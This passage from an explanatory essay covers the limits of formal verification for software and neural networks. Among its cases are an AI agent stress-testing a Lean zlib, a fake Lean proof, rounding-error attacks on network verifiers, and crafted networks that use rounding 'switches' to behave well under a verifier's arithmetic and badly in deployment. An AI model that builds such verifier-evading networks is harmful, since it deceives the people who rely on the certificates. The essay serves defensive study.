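A more recent case has the same pattern. AI agents had written a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. In April 2026, the kirancodes.me post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to break it. The blogger removed the theorems so that the attacker, a Claude agent, wouldn't know the code was verified. The agent ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs, many of them malformed,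 and found two faults.

One was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The proof had assumed that this code was correct. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. It computes this sum with 64 bits, so if n is almost 2⁶⁴ the last carry is lost, just as it is when the ten-bit adder computes 1,023 + 1. The runtime then reserves only about 23 bytes, and the program tries to read far more data into them. A 156-byte file was enough to cause this.

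The other fault was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. If the size recorded in a file was several exabytes, the program tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure, and crashed. The theorem about zlib couldn't have ruled this out, because it covers only data that the program's own compressor produced, and an attacker can write a file by hand. The agent found no memory errors in the Lean code itself.

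Fonseca and colleagues cite a study that found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, 11 of them in CompCert, a verified C compiler. According to kirancodes.me, none of the CompCert bugs was in the verified part that optimises the code.

Verifiers can have bugs too, though according to the newsletter Computer Things, faults in the prover are much rarer than every other way that verified code goes wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) presented a few lines of Lean that appeared to prove the theorem, which had taken mathematicians over 350 years. The proof relied on a function that extracts part of a text. Lean's logical definition of the function gave an empty text for a position far beyond the end, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Trail of Bits used both results to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction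 from which any statement follows.

The kernel, the small core of Lean that checks proofs, wasn't at fault. The proof had used an optional shortcut that runs compiled code and accepts the result, so the compiler has to be trusted too. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and the shortcut appears in that list. Anyone who receives a proof from an AI system should check this list as well as whether Lean accepts the proof.

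### Real-number proofs and floating-point arithmetic

The adder handles only bits, which a computer stores exactly. Most numerical programs, including neural networks, use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds after each operation. Many proofs ignore this rounding.

For example, suppose a pump gives doses of 0.1 mg until its recorded total reaches 1 mg. In exact arithmetic it stops after ten doses, but in the usual double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999, so the pump gives an eleventh. If we treat the numbers as real numbers, we can prove that the total never exceeds 1 mg, but the actual pump gives 1.1 mg. Counting in whole tenths of a milligram would solve the problem.

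The result can also depend on the machine. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. In double precision the answer is 1. Single precision has fewer digits, so the 1 is lost in rounding and the answer is 0. Doing the subtraction first would give 1 in both. When a computer splits a long sum between processors, the order of the additions may change from one run to the next, so a network doesn't always give exactly the same output for the same input, even on the same machine.

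In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to find counterexamples to a verifier's claims. They started with images for which the verifier had certified that no small alteration could change the network's answer. They adjusted the brightness until the claim only just held, then searched for a small alteration that changed the answer when the network ran. They tried 64 images on five implementations and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

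Those images were chosen to be close to the limit, and ordinary ones seem much safer. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a certifier that is formally verified but assumes exact arithmetic. Murray searched through the certified test images for three networks trained in the usual way and found no false certificate at the standard size of alteration.

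Murray then tampered with the network that recognizes handwritten digits, adding a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect afterwards. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in floating point, adding a million rounds away the small digits that carry the information. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. On a network for small photographs, the same change produced at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9%.

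Someone who controls the weights can do more harm by exploiting rounding deliberately. A sum like 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, whose result depends on rounding, can work as a switch that makes a network behave well in the arithmetic the verifier assumes and badly on the machine that runs it. Szász and colleagues built networks that use such switches to detect their surroundings, and these networks fooled every verifier they tested. Rounding is therefore a greater risk for a hospital that downloads a network from a stranger than for one that trains its own.

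One remedy is the margin argument used earlier to compare N with P. Murray calculates the largest difference that rounding could make and certifies an image only if the network's highest-scoring answer is ahead by more than that. This check rejected every certificate that the attacks had shown to be false. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the program that applies it is unverified Python, so it becomes part of the trusted base.

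Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a network's numbers to multiples of a fixed step, like counting in tenths of a milligram. They also want verifiers to state which implementations their results apply to. That may be hard to do from the network's file alone. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that standard file formats leave out details of the calculation that a verifier would need, so a few researchers instead verify the C code that runs the network.

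### Correct software and a successful landing

Dickson uses NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, to argue that correct software is far from enough to ensure a good outcome. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used a verification tool called PropCheck. In Dickson's account, it guaranteed that the onboard software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but it didn't cover the physics of landing or a short circuit in the computer. Dickson adds that about half of all Mars missions had failed and that software accounted for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave 80% of it.

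The description of PropCheck is too broad. Semiconductor Engineering's *Formal Verification Ensures the Perseverance Rover Lands Safely on Mars* says that the engineers used it on the design for terrain-relative navigation, which works out the rover's position during the descent. Siemens, which sells the tool, describes related checks on signals that pass between parts of a circuit with separate clocks or resets. This suggests that the engineers verified a chip design, which is much less than all the software on board.

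The percentages are also rough. Another published estimate is that about 60% of spacecraft sent to Mars fail, and these historical rates include launch failures. If we accept Dickson's figures, eliminating every software failure would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%, because the 20% is a share of the failures. Verifying one chip design would reduce it by less, so correcting the details strengthens Dickson's point.

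According to Semiconductor Engineering, the verified design is "bug-free in all legal input scenarios", so the guarantee covers only legal inputs. NASA JPL's *Tricky Terrain* (2021) describes a system that compares camera images with maps that engineers loaded before the flight, and the rover then steers around the hazards. If a map had shown a boulder in the wrong place, a flawless chip could have guided the rover into the real boulder.

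### Failures that need no bug

Two space accidents involved software that nobody had formally verified, but a proof might not have prevented either. The first was the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. In *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, Young told Congress that the contractor had supplied navigation data in English units when the specification called for metric ones. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so even a verified navigation program would have computed the wrong course from that data. The input violated the program's precondition, but the program could not detect the error because it received only a number without a unit.

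The second was the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996. Easterbrook (2005) explains that its guidance software came from Ariane 4, for which an analysis had shown that a certain overflow was physically impossible. Ariane 5 flew a different path, and about 30 seconds after launch the overflow happened. The backup guidance unit shut down, and the main unit shut down 50 milliseconds later for the same reason. The main computer then read an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. A proof based on the Ariane 4 analysis would have remained valid for Ariane 4, but it would not have covered Ariane 5's flight path.

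Even when the inputs and surroundings are as expected, a program can cause harm through an effect that its specification doesn't mention. For example, a program can meet a specification to accept only the correct password but still reveal that password through its running time, which the specification doesn't cover. If the program compares the letters one at a time and stops at the first wrong one, a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who can measure the difference can find the letters one by one. For a password of eight lowercase letters, this takes at most 208 guesses instead of up to 209 billion.

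Memory is another such effect. One bug in Verdi was in code that its tools had generated from a verified function. The function lists the requests that a server has missed, calling itself once for each. If a server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the function ran out of memory and crashed the server that was helping it catch up. The proof showed that the list would be right, but it assumed unlimited memory.

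Retraining a system can also mean that its proof no longer applies. If someone proves a property of N and then trains N further on new data, the proof covers only the old weights, even if the new network has the same name and nearly the same accuracy. Murray's tampered network shows that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a guarantee still holds. Compressing the weights to fit on a cheaper chip causes the same problem, because it also changes them.

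### Is formal verification overrated?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular software-testing library Hypothesis, thinks many papers claim too much for proofs about AI. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he criticizes three hopes.

The first possibility is that we can verify the networks themselves. Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for existing tools, and that treating its floating-point numbers as real numbers makes the conclusions irrelevant. This is right about any broad safety property but too strong as a general claim. Robustness is a narrow property, but Murray reports that its certification has recently reached networks with billions of weights, and in the tests on ordinary networks, ignoring floating-point rounding did no detectable harm.

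He also criticizes Guaranteed Safe AI. He argues that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why, but writing down a world model is one way of doing that.

The third hope is to use verified software in place of powerful AI. Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software but doesn't expect it to match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people will keep using networks and we'll still have to deal with the risks. He also thinks a world with only harmless AI tools would be unstable, because someone could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and having a robot carry out each answer.

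Proofs can be useful without solving the whole problem. seL4's developers point out that their proofs rule out whole classes of common programming errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Attackers have relied on errors like these for decades, and AI systems are becoming very good at finding them. When the Claude agent attacked the Lean version of zlib, it found no such errors in the Lean code.

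Hatfield-Dodds would probably accept this, since he wants verification to be used alongside other methods. The remaining disagreement is about how much of AI's danger comes from errors that a proof can rule out.

### Tying a proof to a deployment

Someone responsible for a deployment can check much of this. The first step is to confirm that the installed program is the one in the proof. Comparing cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if anything in a file changes, shows whether two files are identical. But the proof is usually about source code, and the installed file is machine code. An engineer therefore has to rebuild the program from the proved source and compare the result with the installed file, or prove that the machine code matches the source, as seL4's tool does.

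Part of the program may also lie outside the proof. In the forum answer *Which code is verified?*, an expert on seL4 explains that the prover reads the kernel's C code from a single file. Every function in that file has a proof or an explicit assumption, or is never called by the kernel. Engineers can generate the same file from their own build without running the prover. They also have to check that their configuration is on seL4's list of verified configurations, because not every property holds on every platform.

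The proof is worth checking again, preferably with different software. Lean (2026) lists several independently written kernels that can check the same proof, so a bug in one is less likely to let a wrong proof through. Fonseca and colleagues recommend running the verification tools on programs that should fail, using the same machines that build the final version. This test would have exposed the bug in IronFleet's build tool.

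Matching a proof to the running system is harder when the system runs on someone else's computer. Dickson points out that a person using a chatbot online can't tell whether a proof is about the system that is answering. *TAO* (2025) describes a partial solution, in which others can repeat a network's calculation and challenge the result if it differs by more than rounding could explain. The method then narrows the dispute to a single operation. This can show that the provider ran the network it promised, but it doesn't show whether that network is safe.

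The next job is to enforce the precondition. A few lines of code can reject an input to the adder that isn't a list of exactly ten digits, or an archive whose recorded size is larger than the disk it is on. Requiring every measurement to include its unit would have caught the Orbiter error. Such checking code becomes part of the trusted base unless it is also proved correct, and it can't check some things, such as doses that a nurse gives by hand.

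Engineers can test and monitor the assumptions that the program can't enforce. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests that, among other things, duplicate messages and interrupt writes to disk, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs. After deployment, the pump could weigh its cartridge and stop if more of the drug is gone than the log records. This would reveal a faulty motor, but not a mislabeled cartridge. Someone also has to act on the warnings. The Orbiter's units error had already caused anomalies on the way to Mars.

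Finally, somebody has to decide what to prove again after each change:

| Change | What to do again |
|---|---|
| Retraining or compressing N, when N runs alone | Every proof about N, and every comparison with P |
| Retraining N, when a proved checker tests its outputs | No proof, as long as the checker and fallback stay the same |
| Editing P, or extracting a new version | The proof about P |
| Updating the compiler, a library or the operating system | The match between the proved code and the installed file, and the tests of the trusted base |
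| Moving to new hardware | The same, plus any proof that depends on rounding, timing or memory |
| Using the system somewhere new | The review of the precondition and the world model |

The last row is the easiest to forget because the code hasn't changed. If the hospital moves the pump from a surgical ward to a kidney ward, every file will still match and the proof will still pass, but the patients will clear the drug more slowly than the proof assumes.
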